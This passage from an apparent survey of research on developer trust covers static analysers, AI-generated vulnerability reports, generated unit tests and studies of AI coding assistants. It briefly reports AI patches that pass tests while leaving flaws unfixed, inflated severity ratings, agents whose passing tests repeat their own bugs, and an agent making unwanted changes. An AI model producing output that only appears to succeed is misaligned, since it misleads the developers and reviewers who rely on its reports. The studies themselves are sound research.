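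Johnson's interviewees most often mentioned that tools offered no automatic fixes or poor ones. One argued that if a tool can identify an error, "you should be able to tell me how to fix it." Others were wary of automatic fixes. One had had to redo automated changes by hand, and another wanted to know whether a fix would alter what his code did. Most wanted to preview the change before applying it. Among Microsoft's developers, 54% would look through as many as ten possible fixes, while 45% would rather spend the time writing their own.

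In early 2018, Google's developers applied about 3,000 of Tricorder's automatic fixes a day. When Google surveyed developers who had received proposed fixes to existing code, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative. The proposed fixes were mostly simple repairs to patterns that the tool recognised well, and the code's owners reviewed each one.

Harder repairs need more caution, because a correct warning can come with a bad fix. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Few patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Some added code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. A developer would trust these patches too much if she judged them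 by her good experience with an analyser's one-line fixes.

Developers also want to be able to disagree with a tool. Tricorder has a "Not useful" button beside each result, which sends a report to the team that owns the check. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the code's author for a correction. If more than 10% of the clicks on a check are complaints, the Tricorder team disables it until its authors improve it. Google counted about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day, so complaints made up about 5% of the total. The real share of unwelcome warnings may well be higher, since a developer who ignores a warning clicks neither button.

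Suppressing a warning is a crude way to object to it, and 46% of developers in the Microsoft survey did so in some way. One of Johnson's interviewees wanted to record a judgement instead, for example that a warning is harmless now but could matter under certain conditions. Coverity stores users' verdicts and reapplies them when the same warning returns. Developers then don't have to reject the same false positive every night, but if someone wrongly labels a true warning as false, the tool will keep treating it as false.

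### What the company accounts cannot show

None of the three companies describes a control group, so their accounts don't show which changes had which effects. Between FindBugs and Tricorder, Google changed the checks, the messages, where results appeared and how developers could complain. It also disabled checks that people disliked, which improves the average response even if nobody's opinion of any check has changed. A company could test timing by randomly showing similar new warnings either during review or the next morning. Facebook's comparison came close to this, but used different sets of warnings.

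All three accounts come from people who built the tools and had reasons to present them well. Google's team openly uses its records of fixes to justify further investment. Coverity's accounts of angry customers are more believable because they are unflattering, but its 30% threshold is based on the company's experience, not published data. The fix rates measure reliance, and reviewers at Google usually withhold approval until the developer has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones, so a developer may make a change she considers pointless because it is quicker than arguing.

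The interviews and the survey produced many of the same complaints and don't share all these weaknesses, but they have weaknesses of their own. Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had already used analysers, and most people Christakis and Bird invited to take the survey did not reply. The survey also suggests that trust may matter less to adoption than the companies imply. Only 9% of respondents had stopped using analysers, and the most common reason they gave (24%) was that their team no longer required it.

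### AI-found vulnerabilities and the maintainers who receive them

Language models now produce security warnings in numbers that their recipients struggle to check. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search important software for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. Where the software is open source, the findings go to its maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and on 2 November they stood as follows:

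| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) both report a much lower number of fixes, 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to what each figure counts. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws on the broader count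 and 4% on the narrower one.

Neither percentage measures distrust, because patches take time and many of the reports were recent. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted a total of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, less than a third of the November figure.

Anthropic also reports a true-positive rate of 94.2% for only the 17% of findings that outside firms had reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as true even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Under Google's rule, a flaw that maintainers choose not to fix would be an effective false positive. The firms could therefore be right about almost every finding even if many of the reports are of little use to maintainers.

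The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is not evidence that other people are finding the flaws first. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, suggests that they are, and doubts the 94.2% because of the rise. The rise is still bad for maintainers, because Anthropic found that it had already reported many of the duplicates to them.

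According to KIberblick, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote in May that hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed findings from Anthropic's Mythos model to one low-severity vulnerability. VulnCheck later counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanner. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and nine were still awaiting a decision. A rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug, and curl is only one project.

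Severity ratings are meant to help maintainers decide what to read first, but they hardly help if nine in ten reports are rated critical or high. KIberblick relays an analysis in which Claude gave those ratings to 91.5% of findings, while maintainers gave them to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, though its maintainers still read them.

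Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that reports from language models have improved from mostly "slop" to high quality, but acknowledges that the company doesn't have enough people to validate all its findings. The service scans projects that ask for it, and some maintainers have chosen to receive findings that nobody has reviewed, which leaves the checking to them.

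KIberblick runs a much smaller search than Anthropic's. It checks every finding before reporting it and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, and it attributes this to the checking rather than the model. The projects and numbers differ too much for a fair comparison, but a maintainer who can reproduce a flaw has much less need to trust whoever reported it.

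## Automatically generated tests: experiments and industrial trials

An analyser's false positive gives a developer a reason to doubt correct code, and she loses a few minutes checking it. A generated test with the wrong expected result can do more harm, because buggy code may pass it. She then has a reason to trust the code and may merge it, and other people will build on it.

### How a generator writes a test

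A unit test runs a small piece of a program on chosen inputs and uses an assertion to compare the result with the expected one, called the test oracle. A test generator has to produce both the inputs and the assertion.

EvoSuite, a research tool for Java, searches for test inputs. It starts with a set of candidate tests, keeps and recombines those that reach more of the code, and repeats this until it has covered everything or runs out of time. Its usual target is branch coverage, the share of possible decision outcomes in the program that the tests exercise. EvoSuite then drops redundant tests, runs the rest and turns the values it observes into assertions. Because it has no description of the intended behaviour, these assertions record the code's current behaviour, whether or not it is correct.

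A language model writes a test's inputs and expected result together, as text. Its prompt may contain the code, a description of the task, existing tests or all of these, and the model can take the expected result from any of them. Other software then runs the test and may send errors back to the model for correction. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) point out in *On the risk of coding before testing* that most earlier techniques assume the present code is correct, so the resulting tests cannot reveal existing bugs.

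### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of establishing what the right result is for a given input. Suppose the online shop gives a full refund up to and including day 30, but the developer has typed `<` where she needed `<=`:

```java
int refund(int price, int day) {
    if (day < 30) return price;   // should be day <= 30
    return 0;
}
```

A generator that tries a price of 50 on day 30 observes a refund of 0 and writes this assertion:

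```java
assertEquals(0, refund(50, 30));
```

The test passes. When a developer corrects the comparison, the function returns 50 and the test fails, so she may think her correction broke something. If the generator had used days 5 and 45 instead, both tests would have had correct expected results and together reached 100% branch coverage, but they would have missed the bug.

Generated tests of this kind are still useful for regression testing, which checks that later changes don't alter behaviour that works today. But a developer may mistake a test that records what the code does for evidence that the code is right.

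### Experiments with EvoSuite

The usual defence of test-generation tools is that a person can correct the expected results, which should be easier than writing tests from scratch. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that tested this. The first had 49 participants, including five who worked in industry, and most of the others were students. The second had 48 students.

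Participants had an hour to test a Java class in which the researchers had planted five faults. They either wrote the tests by hand or started from a suite that EvoSuite generated, and everyone had documentation of the intended behaviour. EvoSuite users were told to edit the tests so that any test revealing a fault would fail. In the second experiment each student worked both ways, on different classes. These were the averages:

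| Class | Branch coverage, EvoSuite | Branch coverage, by hand | Faults found, EvoSuite | Faults found, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option (first experiment) | 85% | 21% | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Rational (first) | 87% | 83% | 2.29 | 2.60 |
| DocType (first) | 15% | 24% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Option (second) | 82% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rational (second) | 83% | 82% | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| DocType (second) | 81% | 27% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
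| ArrayIntList (second) | 79% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

EvoSuite sometimes quadrupled coverage, but it did not reliably help people find faults. With at most a dozen people per group, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The choice of faults should have favoured EvoSuite, though, because the researchers planted only faults that its tests could detect when generated from correct code.

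The generated suites could also have exposed many more faults than they did. For Option in the first experiment, they contained inputs that would have exposed three of the five faults on average if participants had corrected the expected results, but participants exposed an average of 0.38. The number of tests with wrong expected results hardly changed during the hour in that experiment. In the second, some participants reduced it, but most finished with about as many such tests as they started with.

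The exit survey suggests that this was not overtrust, although it looks like it. After using EvoSuite, 19 of 73 people agreed, fully or partly, that they were certain they had found all the bugs, compared with 22 of 72 after testing by hand. Participants may instead have been unable to tell which expected results were wrong. EvoSuite filled its tests with strings such as "MGRFCXLD", and participants corrected more assertions in Rational, a small class that they found easier to understand. Still, 54 of 72 thought it was easier to confirm a suggested assertion than to add one themselves.

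The low coverage for DocType in the first experiment came from a configuration error. EvoSuite could not load a file it needed, so it generated many tests that expected an error that never occurred in the participants' environment. No participant pointed this out. Most deleted some tests but kept working on the rest, even though people who started with an empty file reached higher coverage.

In *Automated Unit Test Generation during Software Development* (Rojas, Fraser and Arcuri, 2015), 41 students wrote both a class and its tests, once with EvoSuite and once without. With the tool, they spent 36% less time on testing and were less certain that their code was correct, though there was no clear difference in its quality. For three of the four classes, students who ran EvoSuite more often tended to write code with more errors, and for three, students who spent longer on the generated tests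 tended to write code with fewer. Each correlation rests on about ten people and could be due to chance. Students who were already struggling may also have run the tool more often.

### Meta's trial of TestGen-LLM

Meta dealt with the oracle problem by giving up on finding existing bugs. Its TestGen-LLM tool, which Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, asks a language model to add tests to a class of tests that people have written. It then applies these filters:

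1. The new test must build.
2. It must pass on its first run, and on all of five runs, which removes tests that pass only sometimes.
3. It must cover code that no existing test covers.

The tool discards tests that fail because it cannot distinguish those that have found a bug from those with a wrong assertion, which are more common. In a trial on 86 test classes for two Instagram products, 75% of the classes gained at least one test that built, 57% gained one that also passed reliably, and 25% gained one that also raised coverage. The success rate for single attempts was far lower. During deployment, only about 4% of roughly 32,500 attempts passed all the filters, so engineers saw a small and heavily selected part of what the models wrote.

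Meta offered the surviving tests to engineers at three events devoted to testing in late 2023:

| Event | Proposed | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Withdrawn | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Facebook, December | 280 | 144 | 64 | 11 | 61 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73% of the tool's improvements, but the table gives 196 of 339, or 58%. The higher figure fits only if it excludes the Facebook proposals that nobody reviewed or that Meta withdrew. Both figures are legitimate, but the lower one better describes what happened to a proposed test.

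Acceptance also fell as Meta's researchers became less involved in submitting and checking the proposals. They submitted the November proposals by hand, and two of them looked through the December proposals for Instagram before any engineer did. The Facebook proposals went out automatically and without explanation, and engineers accepted 69% of those they reviewed. The products and people also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to the missing human check alone.

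The paper gives reasons for only five refusals. Two tests had no assertion, two checked more than one thing at once, and one tested a trivial method. The tests without assertions had passed every filter because a test can raise coverage by running new code without checking anything. The paper does not report any engineer refusing a test because its expected result was wrong. Perhaps all the expected results were right, since the code was already in use, but reviewers may also have seen that a test passed and not checked its expected result.

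Engineers said that the measured coverage gain made the tests easy to accept, and some asked for more detail about it. They also liked that the tests copied the style of the existing ones. Neither coverage nor style would help them notice a wrong expected result. But accepting these tests carried little risk, because a test that passes today and guards against later changes rarely does much harm.

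### How developers judge tests from language models

The main complaint about the older tools was that their tests were hard to read. In the experiment by Rojas and colleagues, 63% of participants named readability as the hardest part of working with generated tests. According to the 2025 literature review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, researchers have since used language models to rename the variables and methods in EvoSuite's tests, or built the models into the search that generates the tests.

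A user study in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) shows the improvement. Ten people with three to five years of Java experience rated 400 tests from 1 to 3 without knowing which tool had written them. Names in EvoSuite's tests averaged 1.78, while those from three tools based on language models averaged between 2.38 and 2.70. For assertion quality, EvoSuite averaged 2.07 and the other tools between 2.49 and 2.95. EvoSuite also came last on layout and on the effort needed to adopt a test.

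These are opinions about how a test reads, so a reader can rate a clear assertion highly even if it contains the wrong number. A good name may even make the mistake more convincing. A method called `noRefundOnDay30` looks like a statement of the shop's policy, whereas EvoSuite's `test12` does not suggest that anyone considered the policy.

In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) measured results rather than opinions. They gave 30 master's students an hour to find defects in a Java library, mostly with ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and compared them with 48 students who had done the same task by hand more than a decade earlier.

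| Average per person | With a language model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Tests that failed on correct code | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Here, unlike in the EvoSuite experiments, the extra tests found extra defects. One likely reason is that the students had the library's documentation but not its source code, so the models had to take expected results from the documentation and could not copy bugs from the code. The library also resembled a standard part of Java, which the models would have known well. The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the two groups studied in different decades, and students who did badly could withhold their results.

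The last row is the best evidence here on whether people check assertions. Each of those tests reported a defect that didn't exist, and researchers could identify many of them because the assertion contradicted the documentation. The students had the same documentation but submitted the tests anyway. They had twice as many tests to check in the same hour as the students who worked by hand, but they were no more careless. About 9% of their tests were wrong in this way, compared with 10% of the handwritten ones.

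None of these studies measured trust with a questionnaire designed for it. At most, they asked people how certain they were about their work, how good a test looked or whether they would accept it. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, lists trust as an open challenge and notes that the field lacks robust ways to evaluate what the models produce. Claims that developers overtrust generated tests are therefore mostly inferred from what developers failed to correct.

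### When one model writes both the code and the tests

A coding agent often writes a function, writes tests for it and reports that they all pass. This gives the developer and the colleague who reviews the change a reason to trust the function without reading it, but the reason is good only if the tests would have failed on a faulty function. If the agent misread a refund rule when it wrote the code, for example, it may well repeat the mistake in the tests.

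Konstantinou and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had five language models solve programming tasks from three standard collections, kept the solutions that gave wrong results, and asked the model that wrote each one to write tests for the task. In one condition, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in the other it started a new conversation with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

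Tests written after the code detected 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did worse when they could see the code. Adding the description to a prompt that contained the code hardly helped, and neither did asking the model to reason step by step or verify its own tests. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

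A developer would not have noticed a problem from the usual coverage figures, because average line coverage was between 95% and 99% for every model in both conditions.

Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and its tests never fail on correct code. If the tests catch 14% of the faults, they stop about three changes, and 80 of the 97 that pass are correct. A passing suite should therefore raise the developer's confidence that a change is correct from 80% to 82%. With tests that catch 25% of the faults, confidence should rise to 84%, and with tests that catch 90%, to 98%. A developer who trusts a passing result from the 14% suite as much as one from the 90% suite is overtrusting both the tests and the code.

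The true catch rate is probably higher than 14%, because the researchers excluded faults that were easy to expose and kept the hardest one for each task. The tasks were also small, and the models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models will write fewer faulty functions, but they may not be better at noticing the faults that remain. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), reasoning models tended to write more tests that passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version. Across all the models in that study, only about 3% of tests written from buggy code exposed the bug.

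*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports more favourable results. Tests written by a language model given relevant project context detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while the projects' existing tests detected 17%. But the study examined tests generated around the time a bug was fixed, when much more is known about what the code should do. The comparison also put the existing tests at a disadvantage, because developers usually fix the bugs their tests catch before anyone records them. The result supports using models to write tests for bug fixes, but it is little evidence of whether an agent's tests can show that its own new code is correct.

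### What mutation testing can detect

Mutation testing checks how well a test suite detects faults deliberately added to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a `+` turned into a `-`, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails. A test without assertions, like the two that Meta's engineers refused, can raise coverage but will detect hardly any mutants.

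The mutation score gives a more realistic view of a test suite than coverage does. In the second experiment by Fraser and colleagues, EvoSuite users covered 81% of the branches in DocType, while people working by hand covered 27%. The mutation scores were 61% for EvoSuite users and 57% for people working by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Mutation testing has the same weakness as EvoSuite, however, if the program it starts from is wrong. One natural mutant of the refund function replaces `<` with `<=`, which happens to fix the bug. The tests for days 5 and 45 pass on this mutant, so the tool reports that it survived. A developer who looks into it will see that no test covers day 30 and may discover the mistake. If the suite also has a test that wrongly expects a refund of 0 on day 30, that test fails on the mutant. The mutation score then goes up, and the developer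 loses the only clue to the bug because the tool no longer reports a surviving mutant.

A replication study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), found that when models wrote tests from correct code, suites with higher coverage generally detected more bugs, but coverage measured on buggy code did not reliably predict whether the tests would detect the bug. Most evaluations of test generators start from correct code, so their results may not apply to a developer who wants to know whether her new function works.

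To catch a wrong expected result, somebody has to compare it with a source other than the code. Writing tests from the description before the code exists is one way to do this that takes little effort, but in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues it still missed three faults in four. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. The resulting suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults, and the paper concludes that people have to check the oracles. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) adds that a human is still needed to get the description right. For the refund function, somebody would have to ask whoever sets the shop's policy whether day 30 counts.

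## How developers judge AI assistants: interviews and observation

Experiments on generated tests show which mistakes developers leave in place, but rarely show why. GitHub Copilot became generally available in June 2022, and within weeks researchers were asking developers what made them trust an AI assistant or give up on it. In later studies, researchers also watched developers work, and what the developers did often differed from what they said.

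### The PICSE framework

Brittany Johnson, who had led the 2013 interviews about static analysis, later asked similar questions about software tools of every kind, from AI assistants to Notepad. Johnson, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Make Your Tools Sparkle with Trust*, interviewed 18 engineers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for about an hour each. The questions covered trust in colleagues first, then trust in tools that write code, generate tests, and find or fix bugs. Johnson coded the transcripts, an outside researcher checked samples of the coding, and the team sorted the resulting themes into five categories. Their initials give the PICSE framework its name. For the developer of the online shop's refund code, its 19 factors might look like this:

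| Category | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Community | Many developers use the assistant and discuss its faults openly |
| | Source reputation | A colleague she respects recommends it |
| | Clear advantages | Other users confirm that it saves them time |
| Interaction | Validation support | It explains each change and offers a quick way to test it |
| | Feedback loops | She can tell it that a suggestion was wrong |
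| | Educational value | It teaches her a library function she didn't know |
| Control | Ownership | She helped to build it |
| | Control | Nothing enters the code until she approves it |
| | Workflow integration | It runs in the editor she already uses |
| System | Ease of installation and use | It works within minutes |
| | Polished presentation | It looks carefully designed on first use |
| | Safe and secure practices | It visibly protects customers' data |
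| | Correctness | Its refund code gives the right answer for day 30 |
| | Consistency | Its code is as good next week |
| | Performance | Suggestions appear without delay |
| Expectations | Meeting expectations | It writes roughly what she expected |
| | Transparent data practices | The documentation says what code trained the model, and under which licences |
| | Style matching | It follows her naming habits |
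| | Goal matching | It fixes the bug she is working on and leaves the rest alone |

Several of these factors could raise trust without making it more accurate. A polished design is weak evidence that the refund code is right, and so is a large community if most of its members write other kinds of software. The engineers also disagreed about some factors. One would keep using GitHub because the brand is so big, while another gave a company's reputation less weight because so many companies make good tools.

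The order of the questions may have affected some answers. One engineer had just been discussing trust in other engineers when she said she wanted tools to explain their changes, as a colleague would. She remarked that she seemed to be treating the tools' changes "as if another person wrote them".

### Ability, benevolence and integrity in practice

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, asked 17 developers at a large technology company to spend a week noting moments when an AI assistant, usually Copilot, satisfied, disappointed or surprised them. The developers then went through these moments one by one in interviews in July and August 2022. This method relies less on general opinions because it ties each answer to a real event, but it favours memorable events. Developers would not note a wrong suggestion that they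 accepted without questioning it, although overtrust is most likely in such cases.

Wang and colleagues group the developers' answers under the three qualities in Mayer's model. Developers judged ability more by practical benefit than by correctness. One trusted Copilot even though its suggestions might not compile, because they were easy to modify. Another would consider dropping it if checking its code took more time than it saved. For integrity, developers looked at whether they knew how the tool worked and agreed with its methods, including its treatment of privacy and copyright.

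Benevolence meant that the tool served the developer's immediate and long-term goals. One participant had to "fight with Copilot" to get rid of unwanted suggestions. Another feared losing "programming muscles" and said of the tool, "It started as a co-pilot, but now it's the pilot." The fear of losing skills fits benevolence fairly well, but unwanted suggestions could just as easily count as poor ability. The three categories came from existing theory, so finding answers that fit them only weakly supports Mayer's model.

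Trust also varied with the situation. Developers were more reluctant to trust Copilot with code that could affect millions of customers, and some would use it for a prototype but not in production. Others trusted it with small, standard tasks but not open-ended ones. An earlier case study at NASA by Widder and colleagues (2021) also pointed to high stakes and the organisational setting. Wang and colleagues describe it as an ethnography, in which researchers study people in their own surroundings, and report that it identified 16 factors affecting trust. The developers in that study used a deterministic code generator, which always produces the same code from the same input. Wang and colleagues caution that the factors may differ for language models, whose output is harder to predict.

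Most participants had no reliable information about when Copilot was likely to be right, so they relied on trial and error. Bad experiences counted for more than good ones. One developer said it took three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it. After an unhelpful multi-line suggestion, this developer decided not to read multi-line suggestions, and so would not have noticed if they had improved.

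In a second stage, 12 other developers looked at animated slides of possible additions to Copilot:

- **Usage statistics:** a dashboard with figures such as the developer's acceptance rate for different kinds of suggestion.
- **Quality indicators:** the model's confidence in a whole suggestion or in parts of it, and its familiarity with the file.
- **Controls:** settings for when Copilot makes suggestions, how long they are and which code it takes into account.

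Participants liked the highlighting of low-confidence code because it showed them where to look. One found an overall score less useful, since even a suggestion with 20% confidence might need only a few changes. Another warned that people might accept code uncritically because of a high score, or reject good code because of a low one. One expected to depend on Copilot more after seeing how much time it saved, though time saved does not show how often the code is right. Another worried that employers would use the statistics to judge their staff.

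Wang and colleagues write that the dashboard "proved to be effective" in helping developers form accurate expectations. This claim is too strong, because participants only saw slides and never used the dashboard. Their reactions show which features developers would welcome, but experiments are needed to test whether those features improve calibration.

### What developers learn from each other

Some developers form expectations of a tool before installing it. In *It would work for me too* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 17 people who had read or written about AI assistants online described how this affected their trust. They wanted to see somebody use the tool on a real project with many files, and to see the suggestions that failed too. One had read that the assistant Tabnine wrote 20–30% of the code in a file, but was disappointed to find that it mostly completed single lines, and stopped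 using it. Another started with lower expectations after watching a video in which the assistant Kite both succeeded and failed.

Developers also used online communities to judge particular pieces of code. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they could see votes, objections in the comments and the author's record, none of which came with a Copilot suggestion. One interviewee cautioned against relying on votes alone, because two or three security specialists might be right to warn of a threat in an answer that a thousand people had voted for.

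Cheng and colleagues then showed 11 developers a mock-up in which each Copilot suggestion came with the number of other users who had accepted, edited or rejected it. One said that seeing hundreds of other users would increase their trust. Another objected that if the code had a bug in their own case, "it's like 100 percent fail for me". A third developer often rejected suggestions just because they were experimenting, so these rejections would not indicate quality.

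These figures are also weaker evidence than votes on Stack Overflow. A high vote there often means that people tried the same answer and it worked, while an acceptance may mean only that somebody pressed a key. If the first hundred users accept a wrong suggestion without checking it, the next user will see a high acceptance rate and have even less reason to check.

### What developers say and what they do

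Developers tend to describe themselves as careful supervisors. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed engineers over time, participants said that checking AI output and deciding how far to trust it was a continuing part of their work. *Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration*, based on interviews with 11 people who used an Amazon tool to migrate code, also describes the human as director and reviewer.

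In *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (2025), Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues surveyed 29 developers and observed 10 to compare how developers define a trustworthy suggestion with how they evaluate one. When developers evaluated code, they most often considered whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct. Their definitions of trustworthy code did not fully match these criteria, and Sabouri and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of support for checking code while working.

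Developers in the study kept only 52% of the original suggestions, which Sabouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that they often revise their trust decisions. Some probably did, but others may have planned to rewrite part of a suggestion when they accepted it, which would not show a change in trust. Wang's interviewees trusted Copilot partly because they could rework what it wrote. To distinguish planned edits from changes in trust, researchers would have to ask developers, as they accept each suggestion, what they expect to keep.

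Developers' words and behaviour differ more sharply on security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug, and no task description mentioned security requirements. In the interviews, most said that they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though one passage of the paper says this of only 12. Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out.

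One of the two noticed that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether there were still any security concerns, and it raised a kind of attack he had not considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

Participants may have done this to save effort in a session with nothing at stake, rather than because they trusted the assistant too much. One said he was satisfied with the result for a research study but would not be at work. However, they had just been discussing security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

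Bappy and colleagues conclude that participants trusted routine and security-critical code about equally, whereas Wang's interviewees said they trusted Copilot less when more was at stake. Both can be true, because a developer who is wary of AI in critical code may not realise that an ordinary-looking profile function is critical.

Some participants had found ways to depend less on their own vigilance. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Another wrote a file of rules for the agent before starting the task, and said this made him more confident when he reviewed its code. Such precautions limit the harm an agent can do even if the developer's trust in it is misplaced.

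### Very familiar and very unfamiliar tasks

Experience with a task affects trust in a less obvious way. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people, mostly recruited in university courses, 25 minutes for a Python or Java task. Of these, 62 could use any AI assistant they liked, while the other 14, who had seldom or never programmed with AI, worked without it. Participants then watched recordings of their screens and labelled each stretch with their intentions, actions, tools and feelings. Wu and colleagues also interviewed 14 of the participants.

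Participants were more likely to accept suggestions when a task was either very familiar or very unfamiliar to them. When it was moderately familiar, they doubted even correct suggestions. One searched Google for a link that ChatGPT had already given correctly. Earlier research had found only that people were more willing to use assistants for familiar tasks.

One possible explanation is that a developer can check familiar code at a glance, and on a very unfamiliar task has no better option than to try what the assistant offers. On a moderately familiar task, she knows enough to have doubts but not enough to resolve them quickly. If so, high acceptance could reflect well-founded trust when the code is familiar and dependence when the task is very unfamiliar. But Wu and colleagues do not report acceptance rates for different levels of familiarity, so the size of the effect is unknown, and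 other researchers have yet to confirm it.

The labelled recordings provide firmer evidence about checking. After adjustment for the task, the share of labelled stretches spent on reading and comprehension was about 15 percentage points lower in the AI group, and the share spent running code was about 10 points higher. Participants often pasted in generated code, ran it and moved on if it seemed to work. Of the 62 people who used AI, 32 completed every step, but only 10 got every step right. Nobody in the group without AI got every step right, but the two groups already differed in their experience with AI, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using it.

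Some people blamed themselves when the assistant failed. One said, "ChatGPT is always right," and assumed that a wrong answer came from a bad prompt. Another spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken. A developer who thinks this way will not trust the assistant less after its mistakes, whereas Wang's interviewee in 2022 gave up on a whole type of suggestion after a bad experience. The tools had improved since then and the people were different, so this does not show that developers in general have become more forgiving.

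### Which factors recur

| Factor | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or useful output | Johnson and colleagues (PICSE), Wang and colleagues, Sabouri and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | Self-report and observation |
| Code that is easy to understand or check | The same four, and Cheng and colleagues | Self-report and observation |
| Control over the tool | PICSE, Wang, Bappy and colleagues | Mostly self-report; one developer set rules during a session |
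| How the tool works or uses data | PICSE, Wang, Cheng | Self-report alone |
| Other people's experience and reputation | PICSE, Cheng | Self-report alone |
| Fit with the developer's goals | PICSE, Wang | Self-report alone |
| High stakes | Wang, Bappy, the NASA case | Interviews and a workplace study; Bappy's coding sessions showed little sign of it |
| Very high or very low familiarity with the task | Wu | Coding sessions and interviews, without figures |
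| Having helped to build the tool | PICSE | Self-report alone |
| Polished presentation | PICSE | Self-report alone |

The best-supported factors are correct output and code that is easy to check, because different research groups found them and some of the evidence comes from watching people work. Agreement between PICSE, Wang and Cheng is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies, because Denae Ford and Thomas Zimmermann of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three. The three studies probably share assumptions about what to ask. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, though that commercial interest did not necessarily bias the answers.

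A factor that appears only once may still be common. For example, having helped build a tool could matter a great deal to developers who write their own analysers, but it would hardly come up in an interview about Copilot.

### Why small samples can find factors but not measure them

A few interviews are enough to discover most of the common reasons for trust. If a factor matters to one developer in ten, and everyone it matters to would mention it, the chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen developers brings it up is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83%. Wang and colleagues stopped recruiting when they kept hearing the same themes, which is a sensible rule for compiling a list of factors. But 17 people at one company can start repeating each other long before they have covered the factors that matter elsewhere.

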